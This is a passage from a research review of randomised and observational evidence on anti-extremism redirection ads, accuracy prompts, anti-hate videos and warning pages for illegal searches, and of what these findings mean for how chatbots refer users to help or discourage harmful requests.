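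More than 600 people may have watched the clip after searching for content about armed groups. There is no evidence that it made any of them more extreme, or that they went on to read what King had written elsewhere. Without follow-up of viewers, no one can show that Moonshot's videos help or that this one did harm.

Moonshot admitted that its vetting had failed. Ross Frenett, one of its founders, said the company was comfortable working with people who had "checkered histories", as many former extremists do, but wanted to know about them beforehand. The organisers had checked the video's content but had not looked hard enough at the speaker. King complained that nobody had asked him, and he disliked the idea of strangers showing his face to people they thought might be violent.

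Alex Goldenberg, an analyst at the Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online extremism, was more troubled by Moonshot's response than by the mistake, and criticised the experiment as lacking transparency. Representative Morgan Griffith, who had raised the case with the head of Google's parent company at a congressional hearing, asked afterwards who was vetting the vetters. A careful person could have researched Moonshot's short list of videos in a few days. Vetting is harder for a chatbot that recommends outside material, because it may recommend a different website to each user and its developer will never see most of the recommendations.

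### When a few contacts might be enough

People who run these programmes dispute that 25 conversations from 57,523 prompts is a poor result. Many people who search for neo-Nazi terms are researchers, students or journalists, for whom counselling is irrelevant, so the number who could have benefited was much smaller than the number of prompts. Those who could have benefited are also hard to reach any other way, since a man who frequents incel forums is unlikely to ask a clinic for help with his views.

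The Canadian practitioners gave this argument some support. One of the two counselling teams said its clients were exactly the people it had expected. These clients mentioned loneliness more often than any other grievance, and several regularly used far-right extremist websites. Moonshot reports that at least one person who had described violent impulses found "positive, hopeful alternatives for the future". The practitioners also said not everyone who made contact was at high risk, though they valued the chance to intervene early.

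The value of a few contacts depends on how many of the people who contact a counsellor would otherwise commit serious violence, and how many of those counselling would stop. Nobody has measured either. Suppose that one in 100 would otherwise commit serious violence, and that counselling stops half of them. Preventing one attack would then take 200 contacts, or about 460,000 prompts at Facebook's rate, which would be very good value for money. If the proportion is one in 10,000, it would take 46 million prompts, and the money might do more good elsewhere. Some of those who made contact might also have found help without the advertisement.

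No campaign of this size could settle the matter by counting attacks. The programmes could, however, follow their clients for longer and, if they had enough clients to need a waiting list, compare them with the people on it. Demand might grow that high, since more than 80% of the Canadian contacts came in the last two months of the campaign, and one team said it could not have coped if all 15 of its clients had written on the same day.

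The practitioners' evidence on timing is more useful for designing referrals. In Canada, 64% of people who made contact did so in the evening or at a weekend. In New Zealand, half of all referrals came through live chat while it was available, and referrals fell sharply when the service switched it off. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that some people lose the impulse to talk before an office opens. Trust also seemed to matter. Visitors to the New Zealand websites spent most time on the pages about privacy and the police, and some came back several times before they wrote.

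### Referrals from chatbots

A chatbot could remove some of these steps, because the person is already in a conversation when the offer comes. Companies have so far built such referrals mainly for mental health. ThroughLine, a small New Zealand company hired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, maintains a list of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries, which its staff constantly check. When a chatbot detects a possible crisis, it passes the user to ThroughLine, which matches them with an open service nearby. In *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, OpenAI explains that users can reach a local helpline through one-click messages.

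In April 2026, Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* reported that ThroughLine was working on a similar tool for people who show signs of violent extremism. Its founder, Elliot Taylor, said it would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to human services. ThroughLine was in talks about expert guidance with the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism that began after the 2019 attack on two New Zealand mosques. Jankowicz's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (2026) describes how the initiative's foundation has since tested 11 chatbots for radicalisation risk with its Elevate benchmark.

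The extremism tool was being tested in April, with no release date, and does not seem to have launched publicly by early December. ThroughLine now offers a general product called FirstStep, whose AI guide talks to users about what they need, then directs them to a helpline, a self-help resource or the platform's own support. An adviser to the Christchurch Call also hoped to offer the extremism tool to parents and gaming forum moderators. Based on the New Zealand figures, parents may use it more than the people they are worried about.

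Taylor argues for the tool partly by pointing to a problem with refusal. He told Reuters that if someone tells a chatbot about a crisis and it ends the conversation, nobody else finds out and the person may still have no support. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, thought the idea good and necessary, but said its success could depend on follow-up and on the quality of the services it directs people to. ThroughLine had not yet decided on the follow-up, including whether to alert the authorities about dangerous users. Taylor said that decision would have to take into account the risk of provoking those users.

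Such alerts might also mean that fewer people accept a referral. The Canadian and New Zealand programmes told visitors that their services were confidential, and the New Zealand one stressed that it was independent of the police. Tang and colleagues interviewed a chatbot user who avoided a crisis line for fear that it would send police to someone's home. People with violent fantasies have more reason to worry about that than people who are depressed.

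There seem to be no public figures on how many chatbot users contact a service after a referral, for extremism or for mental health, though a very large number could receive one. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. At the rate of the Facebook pilot, about 430 of them a week would contact a helpline, but there is no good reason to expect the same rate. Someone who confides in a chatbot about suicide may be much readier to talk to a counsellor than someone who searched for a neo-Nazi slogan, or may have chosen the chatbot to avoid talking to a person.

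*DistressBench* found that chatbots also often recognise distress without pointing users to help, and Nix (2026) reported the same in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*. A useful uptake rate would therefore have to count only users who were offered help, and a company could get more calls simply by offering help more reliably.

Some users do contact the services that chatbots refer them to. In October 2026 the Irish messaging helpline spunout.ie reported a rise in young people referred by AI chatbots (Casey, 2026, *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*). They arrived in greater distress, and staff needed longer to calm them down and called the emergency services when they could not. This is the most direct sign so far that people act on a chatbot's referral, although the rise could simply reflect more young people using chatbots.

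Several things could explain why users who came from chatbots were more distressed. Chatbots may offer the helpline only when a conversation has become alarming, the most distressed users may be the most likely to accept, or the conversation may have made them feel worse. Spunout.ie can evidently tell which of its users came from a chatbot, so if chatbot companies published how often they recommended it, anyone could calculate the uptake rate. Moonshot has reported that rate for its own campaigns for years.

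## Accuracy prompts and persuasive messages: randomised evidence on what people share

Moonshot's redirection campaigns mostly lacked a comparison group, but researchers who study false news and hate speech on social media have stronger evidence. They have randomly assigned users to see short messages and recorded what those users then posted. One of these experiments included 33 million people. The messages typically reduced unwanted posts by a few per cent.

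### Why a reminder might change what people share

An accuracy prompt is a message that gets people to think about whether news is true, without telling them which stories are false. For example, it might ask them to rate the accuracy of one nonpolitical headline. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who helped develop the idea, argue that many people share false stories because they never consider whether the stories are true.

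Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, express this as a formula for how much a person expects to gain from sharing a post, x:

U(x) = −a₁β₁F(x) + a₂β₂C₂(x) + … + aₖβₖCₖ(x)

F is how false or misleading the post is. Each C is another quality, such as how funny the post is or how well it fits the person's politics. Each β is how much the person cares about the corresponding quality, and each a is 1 if they are paying attention to it at that moment and 0 if not. Attention is limited, so only some of the a values can be 1 at once.

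Suppose a false post scores 1 each on falsehood, political fit and humour. A man who can attend to only two qualities at a time gives falsehood a weight of −3, political fit 2 and humour 1. While scrolling quickly, he notices the politics and the joke, so sharing is worth 2 + 1 = 3 to him and he shares the post. If a prompt makes him notice the falsehood instead of the joke, his values stay the same, but sharing is now worth 2 − 3 = −1 and he doesn't share it.

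According to this theory, a prompt will have no effect on people who sincerely believe the story or who know it is false and want to spread it anyway.

### Survey answers and private messages on Twitter

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues tested the theory in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (*Nature*, 2021). In the survey experiments, participants saw real and invented news stories. Some judged whether the headlines were accurate, and others said whether they would share them. The smallest sample was 401 people, according to Nieman Lab. Participants were willing to share 50% more false headlines than they rated as accurate, according to DeSmog's *Nudging Social Media Users to Think Critically Helps Slow the Spread* (2021).

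In other surveys, participants who first rated the accuracy of one neutral headline became more selective about what else they would share. Asking people how funny a headline was had no such effect, and the accuracy question did not change how important people said accuracy was to them. Both findings support the idea that the prompt shifts people's attention without changing their values. But the surveys recorded only what people said they would share.

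The Twitter experiment recorded what 5,379 users actually shared. All of them had posted links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing websites that fact-checkers rate as untrustworthy. The researchers used innocuous automated accounts, with names like "CookingBot", to follow people who had shared such links. Those who followed back received a private message asking them to judge the accuracy of a neutral headline. Each person received the message on a randomly chosen date, so the researchers could compare people who had just received it with people who had not yet received it.

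In the 24 hours after the message, users shared news from more trustworthy sources. Very few replied, but reading the message may have been enough. The improvement could mean that they shared more from good websites, less from bad ones, or both. The experiment was too small to detect an effect lasting longer than a day, and the researchers could not see when anyone read the message.

### A weaker replication and a larger analysis

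The dispute over the size of the effect was about an earlier survey. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020), Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues found that rating one headline nearly tripled participants' sharing discernment, which is their willingness to share true headlines minus their willingness to share false ones. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden repeated the experiment in 2021. They found no significant effect in their first round of data, and found a small one only after recruiting more participants.

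Other questions were whether prompts reduce the sharing of false news or increase the sharing of true news, and how quickly they wear off. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, addressed them by combining all 20 experiments their group had run in the United States between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Eleven of the experiments were unpublished, so a habit of publishing only successes cannot explain the result. The average willingness to share, on a scale from 0 to 1, was:

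| | Without a prompt | With a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 0.341 | 0.309 |
| True headlines | 0.396 | 0.404 |
| Difference (discernment) | 0.055 | 0.095 |

Prompts therefore worked by making people less willing to share false headlines. The change for true headlines was not statistically significant.

Pennycook and Rand describe this result as both a 72% increase in discernment and a 10% decrease in willingness to share false news. The first figure is much larger because people who saw no prompt barely distinguished between true and false headlines, so a small change was a large percentage increase. An earlier finding that discernment "nearly tripled" could likewise involve a modest change in what people were willing to share. The 10% figure is more useful to a company that wants fewer harmful posts.

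The effect lasted through survey sessions of 20 to 30 headlines, though it was somewhat stronger for the first four. It appeared mainly for headlines people found implausible. Prompts had no significant effect among the third of participants who failed most of the attention checks. That comparison is less secure than the main result because the checks came after the prompt.

The 20 experiments are good evidence that the effect occurs in surveys, but they all come from a single research group and could not show what happens a day later.

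### Accuracy advertisements on Facebook and Twitter

*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest tests of accuracy prompts on working platforms. In early 2023, researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, randomly divided 33 million US users into groups. Over three weeks, they replaced an average of 3.2 advertisements per person with accuracy prompts, such as tips for thinking critically before sharing, while the control group saw ordinary advertisements in the same positions. The researchers identified misinformation using fact-checkers, a panel of users and Facebook's classifier.

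About 6.5% of the users had shared misinformation in the week before the trial. In the hour after the advertisement first prompted them, these users were 2.6% less likely than the control group to share any more. The published estimates imply that about 213 of every 10,000 shared some in that hour, compared with about 219 without the prompt, or roughly one fewer person for every 1,750 prompted. The advertisement had no detectable effect on everyone else, because they were already very unlikely to share misinformation.

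The Meta researchers found no significant effect over the full three weeks, even among recent sharers. An effect that lasts an hour can easily be too small to detect when measured over three weeks of ordinary posting.

An academic team tested more frequent prompts on Twitter in 2021 and 2022. Three advertising campaigns targeted 75,763 active users who had recently posted links or hashtags associated with misinformation. The users they reached saw about three advertisements a day for eight to 22 days. The team rotated 50 videos so that people would not learn to ignore them.

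People assigned to the campaigns shared 3.7% less low-quality content than the control group. The advertisements reached only about 60% of them, and those who saw at least one shared an estimated 6.3% less. The effect did not fade while the campaigns lasted. A fourth campaign, aimed at people who had not recently shared such content, had no significant effect.

"Low-quality content" is a rough measure. In two of the three campaigns it meant links to poorly rated news websites, which sometimes publish true stories. In the third, run during a protest in Ottawa against vaccination rules, it meant hashtags such as #freedomconvoy, which people can post without saying anything false. But the results were similar when the researchers counted links to low-quality websites in all three campaigns.

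Lin and colleagues conclude that prompts have to be frequent, because each one's effect probably does not last much beyond the browsing session. They leave open how long the effect continues after a campaign ends. No larger field trial of repeated accuracy prompts seems to have appeared since, so it is still unclear whether people would ignore them after months of exposure.

The reductions are smaller than the 9% to 10% in surveys, as one would expect, because survey participants have to read the prompt, whereas Facebook users can scroll past it. A reduction of a few per cent may still matter on a large platform, because when someone doesn't share a false post, their followers don't see it and can't pass it on.

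### Labels, related articles, nudges and tips

An experiment on Facebook Messenger comes closer to comparing a warning with safer content. In *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2023) recruited people through Facebook advertisements and surveyed them using a simple chatbot. Participants saw two true and two false posts about preventing or curing COVID-19, and said whether they wanted to share each one publicly on their timeline or privately through Messenger. They then received one of the treatments or none, and judged four new posts.

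In the first stage, 4,761 people tried 40 combinations of treatments. The researchers used the results to select four treatments, which they tested on 10,531 new participants. Two were attached to false posts. One was a fact-check warning label, and the other was a set of related articles from verified sources, which added safer content without removing the original post. The other two treatments were general messages. One reminded people to think about accuracy, and the other gave Facebook's own tips for spotting misinformation.

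Without any treatment, participants wanted to share 46.6% of the false posts and 67.9% of the true ones. The treatments changed those rates by the following number of percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Treatment | False posts | True posts |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check label | −0.6 (−2.8 to +1.6) | +0.1 (−2.0 to +2.1) |
| Related articles | +0.8 (−1.4 to +3.0) | −1.0 (−3.1 to +1.1) |
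| Accuracy nudge | −2.3 (−4.2 to −0.3) | +0.8 (−1.0 to +2.7) |
| Facebook's tips | −2.0 (−4.1 to +0.2) | +0.5 (−1.5 to +2.5) |

Only the accuracy nudge clearly reduced the sharing of false posts, by 4.9% of the original rate. The tips reduced it almost as much, but that result could be due to chance. In an earlier version of the paper, *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Africa*, the tips appeared to reduce sharing more than the nudge did, by 7.5% compared with 4.5%. It is therefore unclear which of the two works better.

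The related articles did not help, and any reduction in false sharing was probably no more than about 1.4 points. This suggests that putting good information beside bad may not be enough. The result is less informative about a chatbot that substitutes safer text, because participants could still see the false post and share it with one answer.

Different people also benefited from different messages. The researchers used the first stage to predict who would respond better to the tips, and this group had less digital experience on average. In the second stage, they wanted to share 49.0% of false posts after the tips and 55.5% after the accuracy nudge. A reminder to consider accuracy does little for people who don't know how to judge it. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

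The experiment measured intentions a few minutes after the message, and participants knew they were in a study. Some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

In *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), Kurek, Ashkinaze and colleagues showed advertisements to 28,582 users of X (formerly Twitter) who followed accounts that spread health misinformation. The advertisements asked them to follow a health institution or a health influencer, using either neutral language or language that appealed to their independence. The advertisements did not change which accounts people followed.

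Together, the two studies suggest that people offered good information alongside bad mostly behave as they did before. In the formula's terms, a related article gives them something else to attend to but no particular reason to attend to the falsehood.

### Celebrity videos against ethnic hatred in Nigeria

Some messages try to change what people consider acceptable as well as what they notice. In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) studied 73,136 Nigerian users of X who had posted, reposted or liked ethnic hate at least twice. Half were eligible to see a 42-second video in which seven Nigerian actors, musicians and comedians from several ethnic groups asked people to stop posting hate, saying that it contributes to violence and makes everyone less safe.

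The campaign ran for 20 weeks from November 2023. It reached 45.8% of the people assigned to it, who saw the advertisements about 52 times on average. A language model trained on Nigerian posts identified hateful posts.

Hateful posts fell by 2.5% among everyone assigned to the campaign, compared with the control group. That figure includes people who never saw an advertisement. Among those who saw at least one, the estimated fall was 5.5%. Before the trial, the average participant posted or reposted about four hateful messages a month, so a 2.5% fall is very roughly one fewer message every ten months.

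The campaign also reduced posts of all kinds by 4.6%. This fall was not statistically significantly different from the fall in hateful posts, so the videos may have worked largely by making people post less on X. The accuracy campaigns had no detectable effect on other posts. Jahani and colleagues counted only public posts on X, so they would have counted someone who moved an ethnic argument to a private messaging group as a success.

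The videos reduced hateful posts by 3.2% among the half of participants whose earlier posts were less often hateful. Among the other half, the estimated reduction was 1.9%, which could be due to chance. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect differed between the groups, but they fit the general pattern that people less attached to a behaviour are easier to influence.

An indirect effect may have been much larger. Jahani and colleagues looked at 400 accounts that participants had often reposted. These accounts lost more hateful reposts when a larger share of their audience was assigned to the campaign. They estimate an average reduction of about 53%. People who never saw the videos also reposted less, perhaps because X shows a post to fewer users when it attracts less attention. A private conversation with a chatbot has no audience, so it cannot produce this effect.

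### Whether the Nigerian effect really lasted

Jahani and colleagues report that about 75% of the reduction continued for four months after the advertisements stopped. That would make it far more persistent than the effect of the accuracy prompts:

| Trial | Messages per person reached | Reduction in unwanted posts | Evidence on persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook advertisements | About 3 in three weeks | 2.6% among recent sharers | Present in the first hour, undetectable over three weeks |
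| Twitter advertisements | About 3 a day for 8 to 22 days | 3.7% of all assigned, 6.3% of those reached | No decline during the campaigns |
| Nigerian videos | About 52 in 20 weeks | 2.5% of all assigned, 5.5% of those reached | About 75% estimated to remain over four months |

Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers measured persistence. The obvious method would be to divide the difference between the two groups after the campaign by the difference during it. With such small effects, the answer would be very imprecise. Jahani and colleagues instead calculated how far each person's change in hateful posting during the campaign predicted their change afterwards:

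change afterwards = α + γ × (posting before) + β × (change during)

The 75% is the estimate of β, but that estimate also reflects changes in posting that the videos didn't cause. For example, a woman in the control group who lost interest in politics in January and was still quiet in June would push β upwards, even though she never saw a video. The method gives the right answer only if changes caused by the videos last about as long as changes with other causes.

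Another reason for caution is that the estimate's standard error is only 0.4 percentage points, which is surprisingly small given that the effect of the campaign itself was barely statistically significant. The researchers cite simulations in which the method recovered the correct answer with more statistical power than a direct comparison. It is reasonable to think that some of the effect lasted, but the 75% figure is much less certain than the reduction during the campaign.

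If the Nigerian effect did last longer, repetition is one likely explanation. Seeing a message 52 times over five months gives a person more opportunity to form a new habit than seeing three advertisements. The drop in overall posting also suggests a change of habit, and someone used to spending less time arguing on X doesn't need a video to remind them.

The content of the message may also matter. An accuracy prompt asks people to apply a value they already hold, so its effect should end when their attention moves on. The celebrities in the video gave people a reason to think that ethnic hate was wrong and dangerous. In the formula, the prompt briefly switches on an a, while the video may increase a β. An increase in β would match one of the paths Frey and Rogers describe, in which an effect lasts because people think differently.

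The users' older posts provide some evidence of this. Participants assigned to see the videos appeared to have posted slightly less hate even in the two months before the campaign began. Jahani and colleagues suggest that these participants later deleted some of their hateful posts. If so, some of them had reconsidered what they had already said, which a momentary reminder about the next post would not explain.

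No trial has separated these explanations. Researchers could do so by randomly varying the number of messages and whether each one mentions accuracy or a social norm, then comparing the groups directly after the campaign. The Twitter campaigns used frequent messages, and their effect might also have lasted, but nobody followed the users for four months to check.

### Reminders inside a chatbot

Accuracy prompts help people who would behave differently if they stopped to think, and some chatbot users are like this. A teenager who asks for a cruel joke about a classmate may be thinking only about making his friends laugh, and asking him how the classmate would feel might be enough to change his mind. But a person who asks a chatbot for instructions to build a weapon has had to write out the harmful purpose or a cover story for it. Inattention is a much less plausible explanation for that request,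 so a reminder will probably have little effect.

Accuracy reminders may also be less effective in private. Participants in the Messenger experiment were more willing to send a false post privately (41.9%) than to put it on their timeline (38.7%). The accuracy nudge had a clear effect on timeline sharing and a smaller, uncertain one on private messages. Offer-Westort and colleagues suggest that the nudge may work partly by making people worry about their reputation. That worry may be weaker with a chatbot, because nobody else normally sees what a person asks it.

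In other ways, a chatbot is better placed than an advertiser. Users are waiting for its reply, so they are less likely to overlook the message. Even a reminder that wears off in an hour could prevent several retries in the same conversation.

Whether the reminder helps could depend on its wording. Pennycook and Rand describe a Twitter experiment in which automated accounts, disguised as ordinary users, corrected people who had posted false news. Those people then shared lower-quality news. The neutral question about a headline instead raised the quality of what people shared, perhaps because it did not accuse anyone. A chatbot that tells users their request is unethical may resemble the correction more than the question.

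A conversation can also go beyond a reminder by offering an explanation. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) cites earlier research in which people needed a coherent alternative explanation before they would give up a false one. This favours substitutes that explain something. According to the paper's title, though, talking to an AI made people less likely to believe misinformation without making them better at recognising it later. If the same is true of harmful requests, a good substitute might work for one request without affecting the next.

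In nearly all of these trials, people could still share the original post. If a chatbot withholds the harmful part of an answer and also adds a reminder, either change could explain a fall in retries, so a company would need to test them separately.

The test would also need about 62,000 conversations in each group to detect a reminder that reduced retries by 5%, an effect in line with the advertising trials. Such a reminder would lower the rate only from nine in 100 to about 8.6. Detecting a fall to seven in 100 would take 2,900 conversations per group.

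## Warning pages and prompts to reconsider: the effect of interrupting an action

Facebook and Twitter users could scroll past the accuracy advertisements. An interstitial makes people respond before they can go on, even if only with one click. Many people turn back at such pages, but it is often unclear why.

An interruption can work in three ways. It can inform people, for example that a website is fraudulent or that an act is illegal. It can signal that someone is watching, which makes continuing feel risky. It can also add effort, which may be enough to put off someone who was only mildly interested.

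How a company should design chatbot replies depends on why interruptions change what people do. If the information in the message changes their behavior, the company should work on the wording. If the extra effort of getting past the message does, a blank page with a button would work just as well, at least until users got used to clicking it. If people turn back because they feel watched, they may carry on as soon as they find a service where nobody is watching.

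Comparing a warning with no warning can't show whether people respond to the message or to the interruption. To find out, researchers have to change only the message or only the effort needed to continue.

### From toolbar icons to full-page browser warnings

Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020) recount in *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* that early browser security warnings, such as toolbar icons, mostly failed to protect users. In one experiment, 79% of participants turned back at a warning that blocked their way, compared with 13% at one that did not. The major browsers adopted warnings that interrupt users, and a later study of more than 25 million of these warnings found that they kept users away from malware and fraudulent sites about 75% to 90% of the time.

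Chatbot companies should not expect similar success from warnings. A warning about a fake banking site helps people do what they intended, which is to reach their real bank, but someone who asks a chatbot for weapon instructions wants the thing that the warning is about.

### Disinformation warnings, and whether people need to understand them

Kaiser and colleagues borrowed the browser designs to warn people about disinformation. They first asked 40 students to look up facts on Google. For each fact, the students could use either of two named websites but had to start with the first. In two of the four tasks, the first website carried a warning. Half the students saw a line of text with an icon in the search results, and the other half saw a full red page after clicking. The results for the 40 warnings of each kind were:

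| | Notice in search results | Full-page warning |
|---|---|---|
| Student went past the warning | 33 | 18 |
| Student visited another source | 11 | 23 |

Thirteen of the 20 students who received the notice in the search results did not realise they had seen a disinformation warning. Everyone noticed the full-page warning, but seven students took it for a virus alert or something similar and quickly went back without reading it.

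Across both designs, 21 of the 38 students who understood the warning visited another source, compared with 13 of the 42 who did not understand it. This gap may reflect the warning's design rather than students' understanding, because most of the second group had received the notice that was easy to miss. Among students who saw the full page, understanding the warning apparently made them no more likely to visit another source. The published counts imply that at most 14 of the 24 who understood it did so, compared with at least 9 of the 16 who did not understand it.

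A larger online experiment found an effect in the same direction. Kaiser and colleagues paid 238 people to answer questions using a simulated search engine, with a bonus for getting all the answers right. They tested eight full-page warnings, ranging from a skull with the words "This website is dangerous" to a detailed explanation of disinformation. Participants visited a second source in 86% of the tasks with a warning and 19% of those without one.

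The warning's message had little effect on whether participants visited another source. On a scale from −2 to 2 for how well participants understood what the warning was about, liberals scored 1.41 after the clearest design and −1.94 after the skull, yet they visited another source 87% of the time after the clearest design and 85% after the skull. Conservatives did so slightly less often after the clearest design (76%) than after the skull (83%). The more frightening designs were not clearly more effective than the least frightening ones either. But the clearest designs appeared only 39 times to liberals and 25 times to conservatives, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

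Kaiser and colleagues suspect that the warnings worked through friction, but they did not vary the effort required to test this. Their two experiments suggest that the number of clicks is not the deciding factor. Getting past the full-page warning took two clicks in the laboratory and one online, yet participants did so 45% of the time in the laboratory and only 16% online. This comparison is loose because the tasks also differed in other ways. One likely reason for the gap is that online participants had an easier alternative, since two other results on the same page contained the answer and had no warning.

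People may turn back at a warning when they can easily get what they want another way. A person looking up a politician's party doesn't mind which website it comes from. Similarly, a chatbot user who wants to put on a safe firework display may readily accept a safety checklist, but one who wants the exact firing figures has no equivalent on the screen.

### Decoy websites with randomly assigned warnings

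Jeremy Prichard, a criminologist at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues have tested warnings on people trying to view pornography. They set up a real fitness website for young men and placed a fake advertisement for pornography on it. The advertised pornography was supposedly legal, but the researchers treated it as a stand-in for sexual images of children. Visitors did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers randomly sent those who clicked the advertisement either straight to the entrance page of a fake pornography site or to a warning first, and recorded how many tried to enter the site.

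They have used this method, known as a honeypot, at least three times. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) describes the second experiment, which instead offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman.

| Experiment | People | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
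| Four written messages | 419 | 73% | 48% to 62% |
| Uploading an image | 528 | 60% | 43% (text), 38% (text and animation) |
| Threats and offers of help | 474 | About 75% | 35% to 47% |

The first experiment is the most useful for separating the three explanations, because its four messages interrupted people in the same way. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, warned different groups about harm to viewers, harm to victims, the ability of police to trace internet addresses, or the possibility that the material was illegal. The police and illegality messages worked best. About half of the people who saw them turned back, compared with 27% of people who saw no warning.

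The least effective message turned back 38%, which is 11 points more than no warning, but that difference could be due to chance in groups of this size. If the interruption alone were responsible, all four messages should have turned back about the same share. The 14-point gap between the best and worst messages suggests that the threat of legal trouble added to the effect, but that gap also falls just short of statistical significance.

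A message about illegality is hard to classify because it can be information to someone who didn't know the law and a threat to someone who did. The text in the second experiment, which said that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, had the same ambiguity. One version added a nine-second animation in which a man uploads an image and the police arrest him. That version stopped slightly more people than the text alone, but the five-point difference could easily be chance.

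The third experiment shows that an explicit threat may not be necessary. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* compared a deterrent message with messages that encouraged people to consider confidential help. Both approaches substantially reduced attempts to enter. Fear may still have played a part, because any message that appears in response to a click shows the user that the click was detected, and even a kind message may make people feel watched.

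CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, rates these warnings as effective, which is fair if the measure is whether people enter one website at one moment. In the second experiment, Prichard and his colleagues deleted repeat visits from the same internet address, so the results cannot show whether people who turned back tried again the next day. They also could not see whether anyone went to a different site.

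### A warning and a chatbot on Pornhub

A trial on Pornhub, a legal pornography website, covered far more people but had no control group. From February 2021, UK users who searched for terms associated with sexual images of children saw a warning that such images are illegal and a link to the counselling service Stop It Now. In March 2022 the site added a chatbot called reThink, which repeated the warning and offered the same service. It used prewritten replies instead of a language model, and about 80% of those who responded to it only clicked its buttons. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink chatbot evaluation*, the warning and chatbot appear when a search contains any of more than 28,000 banned terms.

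Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) report in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* that the chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times in 18 months. Users asked it for more information 1,656 times and clicked through to Stop It Now 490 times. The charity that runs the service identified 68 calls and chats that the warning or chatbot had probably prompted. That is about 2.4 contacts per 100,000 appearances, compared with 43 for Facebook's redirection of neo-Nazi searches. The 68 is probably an undercount, because it includes only people who mentioned a warning or chatbot. It also did not help that use of the chatbot peaked at 10 pm, when the helpline had closed.

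The best-known result is that 82% of sessions with a warning had only one warning. Some later papers describe this as 82% of users, but a session is the activity that one browser's tracking cookie records. It can last for weeks, or end when someone closes a private window. A person who saw the warning, then opened a new private window, searched again and got another warning would count as two sessions with one warning each.

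Scanlan and colleagues also had no data from before the warning began to compare with the 82%, so they could not estimate how many people the warning stopped. Some of the banned terms are ambiguous, and many people may have used one by accident or out of brief curiosity and would not have repeated it even without the warning.

They could say more about the chatbot, because the site switched it off for most of July 2023. These figures compare that month with the two previous Julys:

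| Month | What users saw | Flagged searches per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 101 |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 80 |
| July 2023 | Warning only, for most of the month | 88 |

Flagged searches fell over the trial as a whole, so their rise in July 2023 is some evidence that the chatbot had been reducing them. But the site had also changed the wording of the warning in May and June of that year. When the chatbot returned in August, the rate of flagged searches was statistically indistinguishable from the rate in the original warning-only period, though the August test was too short to be conclusive.

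About 37% of the sessions with a warning began with a flagged search, which suggests that those users had come to look for such material. These sessions contained 80% fewer searches than the others but a similar number of video views. Scanlan and colleagues conclude that such users typically stayed and watched legal videos. If those videos replaced illegal material, the change was benign displacement within the same site. But users could also have watched them and then gone elsewhere for what they had first wanted, and the site's data would not show this.

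### Google's new wording and a search engine on the dark web

Since 2013, Google has shown a warning above the results of searches for illegal images, and it also filters the results. In most countries, the old warning mainly gave instructions for reporting the images. In February 2025, Google introduced a new warning that stressed the consequences of looking for them and linked directly to confidential help.

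Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, compared nine countries that received the new warning with five similar countries where Google showed no warning. In the countries with the new warning, the share of sessions with a second flagged search fell by 3.8 percentage points more than expected from the change in the comparison countries (95% interval 2.6 to 5.0 points). Among European countries alone, the difference was 5.6 points.

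Neither version required users to click before continuing, so added effort can't explain the improvement. If the comparison is sound, the new wording, layout or links must have caused it. The main reason for doubt is that Umbach and colleagues had only about three weeks of data from before the change, too little to be confident that the two groups of countries would have followed similar trends without it. In the fifth and sixth weeks, an arrest in Denmark and a police operation in Austria probably distorted searches in the comparison countries. A third version of the analysis, which compared languages within the same countries, failed its statistical checks.

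Users clicked a link to help in 0.73% of the sessions. In the UK, where the old warning already had such a link, the share rose from 0.5% in the month before the change to 1.7% in the month after. Umbach and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether someone gave up or left to search the dark web.

Researchers have also tested warnings on Ahmia, a search engine for sites on the Tor network, which hides users' identities. Ahmia blocks searches for sexual images of children and shows a link to an anonymous self-help programme. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) compared a neutral description of the programme with eight other messages about the law, harm to children, self-control or the searcher's own distress. On seven days, Ahmia chose the message at random for each blocked search.

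All eight messages drew more clicks than the neutral one, which led to a click 12.2% of the time. The published estimate for the best message, which stressed that searching adds to the harm to children, implies a rate of about 20%. Everyone saw the same page layout, so this is good evidence that wording affects whether people accept an alternative. The layout may also have mattered, since even the neutral message had a higher click rate than the 8.7% Ahmia had recorded with an older, more cluttered page.

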